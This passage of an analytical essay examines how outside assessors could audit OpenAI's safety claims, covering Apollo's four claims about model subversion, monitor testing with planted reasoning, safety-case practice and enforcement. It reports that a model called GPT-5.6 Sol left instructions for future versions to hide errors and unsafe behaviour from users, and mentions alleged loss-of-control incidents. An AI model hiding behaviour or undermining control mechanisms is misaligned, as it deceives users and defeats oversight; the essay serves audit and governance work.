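Transluce itself says it does not. WXPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, an NPR report, describes the objections. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, said that only two of the assessors seemed able to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. If an employee not on the approved list approaches Apollo, Apollo must bring in OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Tomek Korbak, who had been OpenAI's technical contact for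 the Hugging Face investigators before the company dismissed him, called September's promise "an awkward overpromise" that OpenAI now wanted to abandon quietly.

OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluations exist yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. It also said that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that there is a process for obtaining statements about things they learn informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads its work on outside assurance, said the company was giving assessors deep access to the tools and models that matter most for assessing its key safety claims. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* also quotes OpenAI as saying that this access will let assessors "uncover failures we may not have anticipated".

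Part of this defence is sound, because accountants also agree a scope in advance and a narrow claim needs only the records that bear on it. Apollo probably doesn't need access to all of Slack to find out whether a grader rewarded cheating. But under ISAE 3000, before accepting a job, an accountant must expect to be able to obtain the necessary evidence, whereas these assessors will find out what OpenAI refuses only during the job. The approved list is a particular problem for unanticipated failures. Somebody who knows about a gap in a log could quickly tell an assessor, but OpenAI can put that person on the list only if it already knows whom to choose.

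Mowshowitz makes a more serious criticism, that none of the four will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices. Lord Cullen asked for this kind of audit after Piper Alpha. An assessor could audit several commitments in the September guidelines this way, for example by picking ten priority alerts at random and checking whether each run paused on time. That check would need less access than most of the work OpenAI has agreed to.

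### Apollo's four claims as auditable claims

Apollo will assess four statements. As worded, none of them fixes all the elements of an auditable claim (policy, scope, records and decision rule), but they are specific enough to say what would contradict each one:

| Claim | What would contradict it | What the wording leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| "Training did not incentivize subversion" | A training task whose grader gave higher scores for subversion | Which runs, and whether one bad task among thousands is enough |
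| "Strong evaluations and red teaming do not elicit subversion" | One test in which the model attempts it | How many tests, and how strong |
| "Models have not attempted subversion during internal use" | One authentic record of an attempt | Which models, which months, and whether the records cover every session |
| "Reasoning behind subversion would be detectable" | A planted example that the monitors miss | How often they may miss one, and who reads the reasoning |

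The equivalent of a policy is the definition of subversion, which Apollo describes as an attempt by a model to undermine its own or its successors' alignment or control mechanisms. UA.News reports an earlier OpenAI finding that a model called GPT-5.6 Sol, during its training, began leaving instructions for future versions of itself to hide errors and unsafe behaviour from the user. On a plain reading, that is subversion. Whether it contradicts any of the four claims depends on whether Sol is one of the models in scope and whether "control mechanisms" include a user who reads the output. Apollo and OpenAI should settle both questions before anyone looks at the results.

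The agreement does limit Apollo's access to particular models and periods, but the claims omit this scope. A bigger problem is that the reasoning traces, rewards and flagged behaviour Apollo will see all come from OpenAI's own systems. These records can contradict the claim about internal use, but by Zhao and colleagues' corollary on coverage, they cannot support it without independent evidence that the transcripts include every session. Without that evidence, Apollo can conclude only that it found no attempt in the records it received.

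The claim about detectable reasoning has to be tested differently, because it concerns what would happen if a model reasoned subversively. Apollo could plant examples of subversive reasoning and count how many the monitors catch. If they caught all of 300, then by Tan's calculation the miss rate for examples of that kind would be at most about 1 per cent, but real subversion by a capable model might look quite different.

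The claim about internal use could be stated more fully, as in this invented example. From 1 January to 31 March 2027, model M did not attempt any action on version 1 of a published list, such as disabling a monitor or altering a successor's training data, in any session in which an employee used it with tools. The records are the session transcripts, written by the research infrastructure, and a count of sessions from the finance department's computing bills. The claim is contradicted if two assessors, reading separately, agree that the model attempted a listed action in a session. It is supported if the number of transcripts matches the number of sessions billed, the bills cover every session, and the assessors have searched every transcript without finding such an attempt. Otherwise it is undecidable.

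This version would miss any form of subversion that nobody thought to list, and searching that many transcripts would again rely on AI agents. It would also be much less impressive to the public. But OpenAI and Apollo could agree on it in a week, and both would know beforehand what counts as failure. The original four are a large improvement on "our models are safe", and Apollo has promised to report the questions it could not assess.

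### Neglected practice or missing knowledge

In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) criticise the foundations of this line of work, arguing that people writing safety cases for frontier AI have neglected the established practice of safety engineers. All three belong to a centre for safe AI at the University of York, where Kelly developed GSN.

The events of 2026 give them some support. Safety engineers learned decades ago to start the assurance case before the system exists, whereas OpenAI published its guidelines after its largest run had restarted. In established practice, someone who does not profit from the system decides whether to accept the case, and the case is written for a defined context, which the phrase "frontier model" does not supply.

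The usual answer is that AI lacks the settled knowledge of hazards that aviation has. Semafor's *View* compares today's models with the aircraft of the 1920s, which took decades of regulation and engineering to make safe. Safety evaluations draw on knowledge from past mistakes, and AI has only a few years of them. People who fear that AI could escape human control would add that learning from mistakes is too dangerous with this technology. OpenAI's point about emergent complexity is a version of the same answer.

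Frontier developers do not know enough to produce a complete list of hazards or a credible failure rate, but that is no reason for them to choose which employees an assessor may meet or to omit the period a claim covers. Judging those practices requires knowing how companies behave, and there is plenty of experience of that, much of it from the Piper Alpha and Nimrod accidents.

The history of safety cases also supports the opposite view, since British regulators turned to them partly because fixed rules could not deal with unfamiliar hazards. The method therefore suits an industry with many such hazards, as long as the people who write a case state clearly in it what they do not know.

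### Who can demand an audit

For now, most outside examination of frontier developers depends on their consent. The November agreements are voluntary, as is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed on 29 September 2026. The accord provides for internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee, but nobody can enforce it in court. ITPro reports that OpenAI presents its embedded assessments as part of its commitments under the accord. That is fair, but a signatory could make the same claim if it appointed a friendly auditor and let it examine very little.

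Legal duties tend to concern documents and records, like the EU's logging rules for high-risk systems. OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework, written to meet California and EU laws, provides for "external expert input". Experts in that role answer the company's questions, but an audit also requires the ability to request logs.

Courts may get further than assessors, because they can order a company to hand over relevant records, including ones it would not have shown an assessor. California sued OpenAI in November, and its attorney general, Rob Bonta, alleged that the Hugging Face incident was one of 80 that showed a "loss of control". OpenAI will presumably dispute the count. A lawsuit is a slow and expensive way to get an audit, and it comes after the harm.

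Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to set up a standards body by early 2027, tentatively called the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. Business Today's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks, urges to set global rules* quotes OpenAI's hope that international standards will create "shared definitions of high-quality evidence". Such definitions would help because each assessor now negotiates its own terms, and readers must judge from four different announcements how much weight each report will deserve.

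InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), a Greek report of 1 December, describes OpenAI's latest proposal. Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, want companies to prove that they have adequate safeguards each time a model is about to pass a set level of capability. For the first level, the proof would focus on whether people can still monitor the model. In effect, companies would have to produce evidence before the model went any further. The proposal leaves open who would enforce this requirement and what part governments would play.

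It also needs a way to tell when a model has reached the level. OpenAI suggests a measure called perplexity, in combination with other evaluations. Perplexity shows how well a model predicts text:

perplexity = e^(average of −ln p)

Here p is the probability the model gave to each word that actually came next. A model that always gave the right word a one-in-ten chance would have a perplexity of 10, and a better model scores lower. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledges that laboratories' figures are hard to compare and that the measure misses gains from step-by-step reasoning. A company could therefore make its model much more capable without changing its perplexity. OpenAI has published its own models' scores over time, but they come from its internal code, and outsiders cannot verify them. Under such a rule, an auditor would have to rely on the developer to say whether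 the proof was due.
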